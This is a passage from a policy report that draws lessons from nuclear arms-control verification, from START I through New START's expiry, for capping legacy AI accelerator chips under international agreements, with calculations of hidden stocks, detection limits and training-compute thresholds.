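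Each government promised to announce every year the largest number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. It could raise or lower these forecasts in later declarations, but neither side was to deploy more than 880 missiles in any year.

The forecasts and the ceiling covered missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers. Only the Soviet Union had nuclear ones with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometers, and it would report their number confidentially. The two governments would also exchange unpublished lists of the classes of ships and submarines that could carry nuclear cruise missiles.

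The ceiling applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so a navy with 880 at sea could have kept any number in depots ashore and loaded them in a crisis. According to the US commentary, 880 was also more than the United States had or planned to have in total. The two governments also renounced sea-launched cruise missiles with more than one nuclear weapon, which neither of them had.

The ceiling therefore did not change American behavior. The American view of verification probably explains this. A government that sees no way to catch a rival cheating has little reason to accept a limit that would constrain its own forces, but it loses nothing by accepting a limit above its own plans.

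A breach would have been very hard to detect. Suppose a navy declared 400 missiles and had 500 at sea. To prove the breach, the other side would have needed to know what the whole fleet was carrying at one time. The two governments agreed to keep looking for effective methods of verification, but when US officials wrote their commentary, nobody had found one and the governments were not discussing the matter.

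The declarations still had some value. Each year would have appeared in five successive forecasts, so each side could have watched the other's plans change and compared them with its intelligence on factories, ships and training. A careful liar could have kept the numbers consistent, but a government openly planning to expand its force would have given several years' notice. The compromise also removed a dispute that might have delayed a treaty limiting thousands of other warheads.

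The ceiling was never really tested. The first declarations were due when START I entered into force, which *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) dates to 1994. By then both governments had promised to take these missiles off their ships, and US officials expected both declarations to fall to zero.

For chips, a cap that covered only deployed items would be even weaker, because stored accelerators are so easy to install.

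### Political and legal commitments

The two governments made the declarations "politically binding" rather than legally binding. The US commentary explains that a legal commitment obliges a party under international law and gives the other party the right to enforce it, while a political commitment comes with no rules about compliance, changes or withdrawal. A government that abandons a political commitment breaks its word and may face a political response, but no legal penalty.

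The distinction also mattered under US law. The government could obligate the country to limit its armaments only through an act of Congress or a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Officials concluded that this law did not apply to the declarations, because they created no legal obligation, and sent them to the Senate only for information.

Ifft (2026) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* that any legally binding successor to New START would probably need Senate approval, which could be a major complication. But a political agreement might not allow inspections, because Russian negotiators have maintained in informal discussions that visits to sensitive sites and exchanges of sensitive data require a legally binding document. Ifft adds that President Vladimir Putin has overridden such requirements before.

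The governments that exchanged declarations in 1991 owned the missiles, but private companies own most AI accelerators. A government that promised to declare its country's legacy chips would therefore need a domestic law requiring owners to report them, even if its promise to other governments was political and not legally binding.

### The Backfire bomber

The Soviet Union made a second political commitment on the same day, about the Tupolev-22M bomber, which Americans called the Backfire. The United States wanted to count it as a heavy bomber. The Soviet Union maintained, as it had in the SALT II negotiations, that the plane was a medium bomber and did not belong in the treaty.

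If START I had classed the Backfire as a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles, each one would have counted as one warhead and one bomber. A fleet of 500 would have used only 500 of the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed, but almost a third of the 1,600 missiles and bombers.

The parties left the Backfire out of the treaty, and in return the Soviet Union promised to have no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy. It could not use spare room under one limit to exceed the other. It also promised not to give the plane intercontinental range in any way, including by equipping it for refueling in flight. The commitment was to last as long as the treaty.

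These promises were easier to monitor than the one about cruise missiles, because the Soviet Union could not readily hide several hundred large aircraft from satellites. Refueling equipment on a plane's nose would also be visible, and so would the training flights that crews need. The division between air force and navy was harder to check because both flew the same model, so an observer would have to rely on where each plane was based. Crews could also have stored refueling equipment and installed it in a crisis.

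US officials do not report how many Backfires were in service in 1991, so it is unclear whether the limits required any reduction. The limits mainly prevented an unlimited buildup of a bomber that the treaty did not count. The promise on refueling had one advantage over the numerical limits, because a single confirmed refueling would have shown a breach.

### Withdrawing tactical weapons

Less than two months after signing START I, the two governments made much larger promises about *tactical* weapons, which are shorter-range nuclear arms such as artillery shells, torpedoes and bombs for fighter aircraft. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, including the nuclear Tomahawks. It would also destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range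 ground-launched missiles. A week later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin reinforced them in 1992.

These *presidential nuclear initiatives* were political commitments without inspections or an agreed count of the weapons. They were quick to make because neither side had to negotiate definitions or wait for a parliament's approval. But they left the two governments with no shared record they could later use to establish what each had done.

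The United States says it removed thousands of warheads and missiles from its stockpile and destroyed them. For Russia there are only estimates. Pomper, Alberque and colleagues (2022), in *Everything Counts*, chart estimates of both stockpiles over thirty years:

| Tactical warheads | 1991 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 15,000 to 21,700 | about 1,900 |
| United States | about 7,600 | about 230 |

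The high and low estimates for the Soviet Union in 1991 differ by 6,700 warheads, which is more than START I's limit for either side. Even from the low estimate, the Russian stockpile fell by about 87 percent. If these figures are roughly right, behavior changed greatly after 1991, but the promises may not have been the main cause. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and old warheads are expensive to maintain.

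American officials now describe the Russian record very differently. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that one side had honored the initiatives and the other had disregarded them. He said Russia had failed to remove or destroy its shorter-range systems and had instead modernized and expanded them. The text of his address appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

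Taken literally, DiNanno's claim is hard to reconcile with a fall of 87 percent or more. He made it while explaining why the United States should not continue New START, which left these weapons out. But he could be right that Russia kept some categories of weapons it had promised to give up, and a smaller stockpile can include newer weapons. The initiatives provided no way to check. No American inspector had counted the Soviet weapons in 1991 or watched their destruction, and Ifft points out that Russia has never revealed the size of its nuclear stockpile.

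Inspectors would have had difficulty counting warheads in any case, because warheads are small and mobile. Pomper and colleagues explain that technicians also regularly replace warhead parts, which makes it hard even to define what counts as a warhead. They propose starting with a data exchange that draws on historical stockpile records and uses cryptography to protect secrets. Old records would help because a government that lied about its present stockpile would also have to invent a consistent history for it.

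Ifft suggests an even simpler start, in which governments would declare the total size of their stockpiles without any intrusive monitoring and report changes periodically. They could add types and locations later, once they were comfortable with the process. The value of such a declaration was already at issue in 2020, when the first Trump administration and Russia tentatively agreed to freeze their stockpiles for a year but could not agree on verification. The freeze never took effect, so the United States avoided relying on a promise it could not check, but it also got no declared total to compare with later intelligence.

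The initiatives' greatest weakness may be that a government can abandon them gradually. DiNanno listed new shorter-range nuclear forces among the steps the United States could take after New START. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning nuclear guidance that would put more emphasis on tactical weapons. Neither government has to announce that it is withdrawing from its 1991 promises, so it is hard to tell when one has withdrawn.

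### The Moscow Treaty

In May 2002, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. It was legally binding but had no verification provisions of its own. Each country agreed to reduce its strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by December 31, 2012. The treaty did not define a strategic nuclear warhead and had no counting rules, according to *Nuclear Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress (Woolf, 2008).

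Russia had asked for rules like START I's. According to some reports, it wanted to count each missile as carrying the most warheads it could hold, even if some had been removed. The United States wanted to count only "operationally deployed" warheads, leaving out those in storage and any that submarines under overhaul could carry. Under START I's rules, the missiles, submarines and bombers it planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads, so it could not have kept them all. The treaty let each government use its own definition.

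The limit was also due to apply on only one day, December 31, 2012, when the treaty would expire. The treaty set no intermediate targets, so each side could pause or reverse its reductions until then. Either side could also withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. American negotiators had at first wanted a right to exceed the limits temporarily, but they did not need it because no limits applied before the final day.

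The two governments relied on START I to monitor each other's reductions, and its inspections and data exchanges continued until 2009. But those inspections checked only whether a missile carried too many warheads. For example, the US Navy covered the reentry vehicles on its Trident missiles with a shield that had eight spaces. Russian inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no more than eight warheads, but they could not tell a missile with four from one with eight, so they could not check a limit on the warheads actually deployed.

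Woolf cites press reports that US intelligence agencies told the administration that Russia might be able to deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection. An excess of 300, for example, would be about 14 percent of the 2,200-warhead limit. The agencies reportedly also thought that extending START I to 2012 would make monitoring easier, but the two governments let it expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit was due to apply.

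The treaty probably changed little about either arsenal. Bush had announced the range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads as a unilateral American plan six months before the signing. Russia could not afford to maintain its old forces and had wanted a lower limit of 1,500. The United States was down to about 2,200 deployed warheads by July 2009, according to Pifer. New START replaced the treaty in 2011, before its final day.

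Both governments nevertheless found some value in the treaty. Bush had first thought a handshake would be enough, but he came to want a document that would outlast both presidents. Russia gained formal recognition as an equal partner and some assurance that American forces would shrink along with its own. The US Senate approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0 and required the president to report every year on both countries' reductions.

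The treaty's main lesson for chips is that annual limits would work better than a single deadline. If an agreement capped legacy chips only on a date ten years away, owners could keep and use as many as they liked until then. Annual limits would also give the parties a series of declarations to compare.

### New START after the inspections stopped

New START, which limited the warheads actually on missiles, restored inspections in 2011. In its last years, it tested how much a numerical limit is worth after verification stops.

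Inspections stopped first, because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to resume them when the United States was ready. On February 28, 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) attributes the decision partly to unsatisfactory implementation. According to Ifft, Russia had questioned whether American changes to some submarine launchers and B-52H bombers left them unable to carry nuclear weapons, and it stopped providing data because of US support for Ukraine.

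The United States considered the suspension legally invalid but responded by ceasing to share its own data in March 2023 and withholding notifications about individual missiles and launchers from that June. The joint commission that was supposed to settle disputes no longer met, and the two countries stopped exchanging missile test data.

Russia still promised to observe the treaty's central limits, including the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it had reported 1,549.

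The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the State Department's account of compliance in 2024, describes the information American analysts had lost. Twice a year, Russia had declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. During an inspection, it also had to declare how many reentry vehicles were on every deployed missile at the base. Inspectors then chose one missile to look at, which they could do up to ten times a year. Between declarations and inspections, Russia sent notifications of changes.

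Satellites could not supply this information, but they were still useful. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Although it could not certify Russian compliance, it did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened US national security. An excess of 1 percent would be about 16 warheads, which would fit on a few missiles and make little military difference.

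American officials acknowledged that even full inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number. Inspections also deter false declarations, because a government that gives a false number risks being caught when inspectors may choose any missile at a base. A promise to respect a limit does not create that risk. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise but declined to discuss the American concerns.

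It is hard to know whether the limit still affected Russian behavior. Russia may have stayed near 1,550 because of its promise, because it saw no advantage in deploying more, or because it expected the United States to respond if it did. The promise was still useful to the United States, which could compare it with satellite evidence and cite it if a large increase became visible.

Old data would be less of a problem for legacy chips than for warheads, provided that manufacturers had stopped making the chips. A government can move warheads between storage and missiles, so a count from 2022 does not show the maximum for 2024. The number of legacy chips in a country could grow only through imports or if undeclared stocks turned up. If the first declaration was complete and imports were under control, the declaration would still give an upper limit for years, even if inspections stopped, but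 it would no longer show where the chips were or which still worked.

### Limits without a treaty

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called this a good idea. But Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had given no formal reply when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. According to press reports, American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but US officials did not.

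On February 11 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. He said he had reason to believe that the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. This pledge was weaker than Russia's promises after the suspension, when a treaty was still in force and the United States held that Russia remained legally bound by it. It also depended on American behavior that Russia could not fully observe. For example, a US submarine that returned to sea with two extra warheads on each missile would look the same from outside.

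SALT II set a precedent for observing limits informally. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to respect the treaty as long as the other did, although the United States never ratified it. Mayhew and colleagues write that the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1980s as relations worsened. SALT II limited launchers and bombers, which satellites could count without inspections. New START's limits on missiles, launchers and bombers could work informally in much the same way, but its limit on warheads could not.

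Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators of New START, still saw value in a temporary informal arrangement. She told the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, that the United States should not have to deal with China's nuclear buildup and a rapid increase in Russian deployed warheads at the same time. An informal limit could help even if neither side could detect a few extra warheads, because she feared a large and fast increase. DiNanno, by contrast, told the Conference on Disarmament that limits binding only the United States and Russia were no longer appropriate. He pointed out that the United States had reserve warheads that it could deploy if the president chose to.

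Six months after the expiry, a Russian foreign ministry official told the newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not in contact on nuclear arms control. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals. It also notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks.

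The three leaders set no start date for the dialogue. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. By early December there were still no negotiations on new limits, and neither the United States nor Russia was giving the other the data it would need to check the old limits.

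## Undeclared chips and the size of the cap

American supporters of New START promised only to detect an excess of Russian warheads large enough to matter, and to detect it early enough to respond. A cap on legacy chips would need a similar standard that covers undeclared chips.

### Detecting a violation in time

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the usual definition of effective verification in 1988, when the U.S. Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under his definition, verification is effective if the United States can detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit from it. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, written in 2010 for the debate on New START, quotes this definition.

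This standard tolerates small violations. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, conceded that his analysts would struggle to count Russian warheads and the mobile missiles held in reserve. As secretary of defense in 2010, he nevertheless judged that Russia could not cheat on a militarily significant scale under New START. One of his reasons was that American submarines at sea would survive an attack however many warheads Russia added.

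SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded in the 1980s that a verification system is workable only if violations are judged by their military significance. But people who disagree about military strategy also disagree about which violations are significant. One senator complained in the Congressional Record (2010) that officials were in effect admitting that Russia cheated but saying it did not matter. He argued that the same amount of cheating has a larger effect when permitted arsenals are small.

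The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has put numbers on both parts of the standard. It sets a *significant quantity* for each material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match these conversion times. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

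For chips, the significant quantity would be the number of operations needed for a prohibited act, such as training a model above an agreed size. The conversion time would be how long a party's chips would take to perform those operations.

Detecting a violation helps only if somebody then stops it. Ifft wrote a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts. In it, he calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

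### Why the first inventory matters most

A cap on declared chips does not limit undeclared ones. Suppose a party is allowed to keep 100,000 legacy chips, declares exactly that many, and hides 50,000 more in a warehouse. Inspectors could confirm the declared total every year without ever finding the hidden chips.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the IAEA's original inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger version.

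American intelligence also overlooked complete missiles. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reports that the United States first learned of SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria when East Germany announced in 1990 that it was destroying some. None of the three countries was a party to the treaty, so it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken it. A government could similarly hide chips by moving them to a friendly country outside the agreement.

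Newly made chips would be easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. If monitors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement took effect. But a chip missing from the first inventory could stay hidden for as long as it worked. Legacy chips are the hardest to track because manufacturers would have sold nearly all of them before monitoring began.

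New START required a complete database within 45 days of entry into force. By then, American and Russian inspectors had spent 15 years visiting each other's bases under START I, so each side had a good idea of what the database should contain. Scher and colleagues would allow 120 days for the first register of AI chips, and nobody would have an earlier register to compare it with. It would list the location, type, number and network connections of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Under their timetable, authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest clusters would take two years, so the first register would probably be incomplete even if every government were honest.

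A cap could make the inventory less accurate by giving parties a reason to underreport. If a party had 150,000 legacy chips and a cap of 100,000 took effect on the day of the declaration, declaring them all would mean giving up 50,000. To avoid this, the parties could collect declarations first, with no penalty for a high number, and then lower the cap in steps. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments pay owners who come forward with chips, including broken ones that somebody might otherwise repair.

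Owners would also have less reason to hide chips if they had a legal alternative. The U.S. Senate report argued that Russia had little reason to stockpile warheads secretly under New START, because the treaty allowed it to build up the same reserve openly. A chip agreement could let owners exchange declared legacy chips for trusted ones, which would make a hidden legacy chip less valuable than a declared one.

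### Chips that nobody has traced

The best public estimate of how many chips an inventory might miss comes from comparing the number produced with the number researchers can trace to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

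An untraced chip is not necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster would be that large only if one owner had gathered all the missing chips, which seems unlikely. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone.

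Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI identified the facilities that house about 15 percent of the chips, or some 3 million. It looked only for large sites, using public sources, so governments with access to sales records and building permits could find many more. But a company that had bought 200,000 chips legally could lend 50,000 to a secret government project and still appear in the records as the owner of all of them.

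Even a good estimate of total production could be off by many chips, since an error of 1 percent would be about 200,000 chips. Sales also continue, so the parties would have to recalculate the total for the day the agreement took effect.

The totals do not separate old chips from new ones, so it is uncertain how much of the world's stock would belong in a legacy tier and what share of the missing chips are legacy chips. This uncertainty matters for negotiating the tier, but it hardly affects the danger from hidden chips, because an undeclared chip can do prohibited work whether or not anyone can forge its key.

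### What satellites can find

Satellite images can help find undeclared chips without relying on sales records. Nearly all of the 10 megawatts that 10,000 H100s draw becomes heat. A facility needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove that heat, and these are conspicuous beside a building of only 2,000 square meters.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A facility with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

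Electricity records would narrow the search only a little. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and an owner with its own generator would not appear in a utility's records.

The limit of 10,000 H100s rests on one test of facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively concealing its chips could keep facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s undetected, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be better than public researchers at finding such facilities. A rough calculation could reasonably use 10,000 H100s as a low value and 100,000 as a high value for a single hidden site, and 1 million as a pessimistic value for all of a large country's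 hidden chips.

### A condition for the cap

Suppose a party has *M* declared legacy chips that it could misuse before anyone stopped it, and *H* hidden chips, both measured in H100-equivalents. Let *s* be the speed of one H100, *e* the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* the time from the start of the violation until somebody stops it. If the prohibited act takes *C* operations, the party cannot complete it in time as long as

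(*M* + *H*) × *s* × *e* × *t* < *C*.

The number of declared chips that the party could misuse must therefore stay below

*C* / (*s* × *e* × *t*) − *H*.

This formula does not come from any draft agreement. It applies Nitze's standard to chips, and the caps calculated from it below are illustrative.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

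The cap can be higher than *M* if some declared chips are hard to misuse, for example because inspectors have isolated them in small groups or the agreement requires their owner to keep them switched off. If a party could turn only a quarter of its declared legacy chips to prohibited work before inspectors intervened, the cap could be four times *M*. However, *H* should include chips that the agreement exempts from monitoring. Scher and colleagues would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, so 1,000 owners could legally have a total of 16,000, which a government might gather up.

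### Thresholds in draft agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit on training. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would set the limit at 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would set it at 10²⁴ and would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

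| Proposal | Prohibited above (operations) | H100s that reach this in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 321,500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 3,215 |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10²⁴ | 322 |
| Scher and colleagues, existing models | 10²³ | 32 |

The smallest facility that satellites reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s. In 90 days, it could perform three times the computation at which Al Ramiah and colleagues' prohibition would begin, and about thirty times the limit for new models in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only 3 percent of a limit of 10²⁷ operations.

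The limit for existing models is the hardest to protect with a cap. Thirty-two H100s fit in four servers, and developers have already published the weights of many large models, so anyone could download one and continue training it.

Miotti and colleagues would also limit the speed of a single cluster to 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, which would give other governments much longer to find it. A party could try to get around such a limit by training one model across several clusters.

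### Hidden stock and response time

The number of declared chips that it would be safe to leave a party able to misuse depends on the training limit, the hidden stock and the response time.

| Training limit | Hidden H100s | 90-day response | 30-day response | 7-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 10,000 | 311,500 | 954,500 | 4.1 million |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 221,500 | 864,500 | 4.0 million |
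| 10²⁷ | 1 million | none | none | 3.1 million |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | none | none | 31,300 |
| 10²⁵ | 100,000 | none | none | none |

"None" means the hidden chips could complete the prohibited run alone, so the party would be a danger even if it scrapped every chip it had declared. With a training limit of 10²⁴, every case shown would be "None". Ten thousand hidden H100s would complete a run of that size in about three days.

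A cap on legacy chips could therefore be useful in an agreement with a training limit near 10²⁷. With a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, the cap would help only if the parties had first found nearly all the hidden chips or could stop a violation within days.

Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would train with 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast, and would achieve 50 percent of its peak speed. Each chip would then do 2.5 times as much work as in the calculation above, so the cap would have to be lower. With a limit of 10²⁷, a 90-day response and 100,000 hidden chips, the party could safely have only 28,600 declared chips available for misuse instead of 221,500. The cap has to work against a competent violator, even though hidden chips scattered among many sites would probably be much less efficient.

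Using one response time for all chips is also unrealistic. Inspectors who visit a declared site every month might notice an unauthorized run within 30 days, while a hidden site might operate for half a year before an intelligence agency found it. In 180 days, 100,000 hidden chips would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the limit were 10²⁷, the remaining operations would be enough for about 364,000 declared chips to run unauthorized work for 30 days. A hidden site that ran for 290 days would pass the limit by itself.

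Governments could easily spend most of the response time arguing. They would have to agree on what the evidence meant, confront the suspected violator and decide what to do. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, demands for a temporary pause and even physical attacks. A training run would continue under sanctions until its owner gave in, so the response time should be counted until the chips stop running.

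The hidden stock would be awkward to negotiate, because each government would have to tell the others how many chips it suspected them of hiding. For violations that are small separately but large together, Baker and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which the parties set the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. With a training limit of 10²⁷ and a 90-day response, the cap on declared chips available for misuse would be about 160,000, and each government's intelligence agencies would have to rule out a hidden stock larger than that. The two fleets in the earlier example, at 58,000 and 75,600 H100-equivalents by TPP, would both fit under this cap.

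### Breakout and the American hedge

A party could also withdraw from the agreement or ignore it, and openly misuse its declared chips. This rapid move from permitted holdings to a prohibited capability is called *breakout*. A party with 221,500 H100s would need about 130 days to perform 10²⁷ operations at 40 percent of peak speed, which is within the range the IAEA estimates for converting low-enriched uranium for use in a weapon. With 3 million H100s it would need less than ten days, similar to the estimate for plutonium metal, so monthly inspections would be far too slow.

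New START left room for breakout by design. The United States met the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads mainly by moving warheads from missiles into storage. Pifer estimated that it could reload enough of them within months to deploy perhaps more than 3,000. American officials considered this reserve a hedge, because Russia would gain little by secretly adding a few hundred warheads if the United States could openly add more than a thousand.

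The U.S. Senate report acknowledged that Russian worries about the warheads stored as a hedge might lead Russia to build up a reserve of its own. New START did restrict how far such reserves could go. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty limited non-deployed launchers to prevent either country from expanding its forces quickly.

Legacy chips would be a weaker hedge than stored warheads. Returning a warhead to a missile adds to deterrence even if the other side reloaded its missiles first. But if a violator starts a training run 90 days before the other side, and both have the same number of chips, the violator will finish 90 days earlier. The other side could catch up only if it had more chips or used them better.

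Whether a hedge makes sense also depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments mainly want to prevent a rival from getting ahead, the threat of a matching run might deter a violation. But Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. For that purpose, a matching run would add to the danger.

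Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft leaves a short breakout time because it lets existing chips keep working. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept the greater risk so that people can keep using existing AI models. Their draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters. A country planning a breakout might ignore this rule too.

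### How the cap shrinks

The cap also has to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year. The training limit would have to fall at the same rate, and the cap on legacy chips even faster, because the hidden chips remain.

Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁷ operations and the response takes 90 days:

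| Years after the start | Operations needed | Declared chips available for misuse, with 10,000 hidden | The same, with 100,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 311,500 | 221,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 97,200 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 25,700 | none |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,900 | none |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | none | none |

With 100,000 hidden chips, the number falls by 97 percent in the first year and reaches zero after about 13 months. With 10,000, it reaches zero after a little over three years. Finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips would give the parties about two more years. Old chips also break down, but even if a tenth of the hidden chips failed every year, the stock would shrink much more slowly than the number of operations needed.

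The parties could also keep the original cap by responding faster. Cutting the response time to a third makes up for one year of progress, so they would need to respond within 30 days after one year, 10 days after two and just over 3 days after three. Governments might manage 30 days with inspectors already on site. A 3-day response would probably require a way to cut off the chips' power without waiting for a political decision.

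Progress is not always steady. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another improvement of that size would cut the number of H100s needed for a prohibited run from 321,500 to about 45,000. A party with 100,000 hidden chips could then complete the run without any declared ones, and the other parties might not know about the improvement until someone published it.

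Even without such a jump, after a little more than three years fewer than 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in 90 days, and the facility housing them would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones does.

From then on, no limit on declared chips, legacy or trusted, would be enough. Baker and colleagues think an agreement probably cannot prevent a particular AI capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread. If governments needed longer, they could slow these improvements by restricting chip production and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms, though Baker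 and colleagues call this option costly.

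## A capped tier compared with scrapping, switching off or guarding old chips

A cap on legacy chips could protect a training limit for only a few years. The parties could instead scrap the old chips, switch them off or watch them closely, so a legacy tier has to offer something these alternatives do not.

### The argument for a separate tier

The case for the tier has five premises:

1. Legacy chips are too valuable to destroy all at once.
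2. The parties can put an upper limit on how many there are.
3. Nobody can prove from a distance what the chips are doing.
4. The parties can tolerate a limited amount of computing whose purpose nobody has proved.
5. A separate cap keeps doubts about legacy chips from spreading to the count of trusted ones.

If all five premises hold, the parties should let owners keep using legacy chips up to a fixed limit. Each premise faces a serious objection.

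Old chips lose value quickly. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years and point out that governments have scrapped more durable things. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers gave up dozens of large warships. Buying 20,000 H100s from their owners would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, which a large government could afford. Replacing them would be harder, because chips secure enough for remote monitoring might be four years away, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If governments scrapped the old chips before then, the companies and hospitals that use them might have no replacement that the parties trusted. This reason for keeping old chips will disappear once trusted replacements are on sale, so the tier should end at about that time.

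Chips that owners hide are a problem for every alternative as well as for a cap, because inspectors can shred, seal or switch off only the chips they know about. The cap calculation already allows for a suspected hidden stock.

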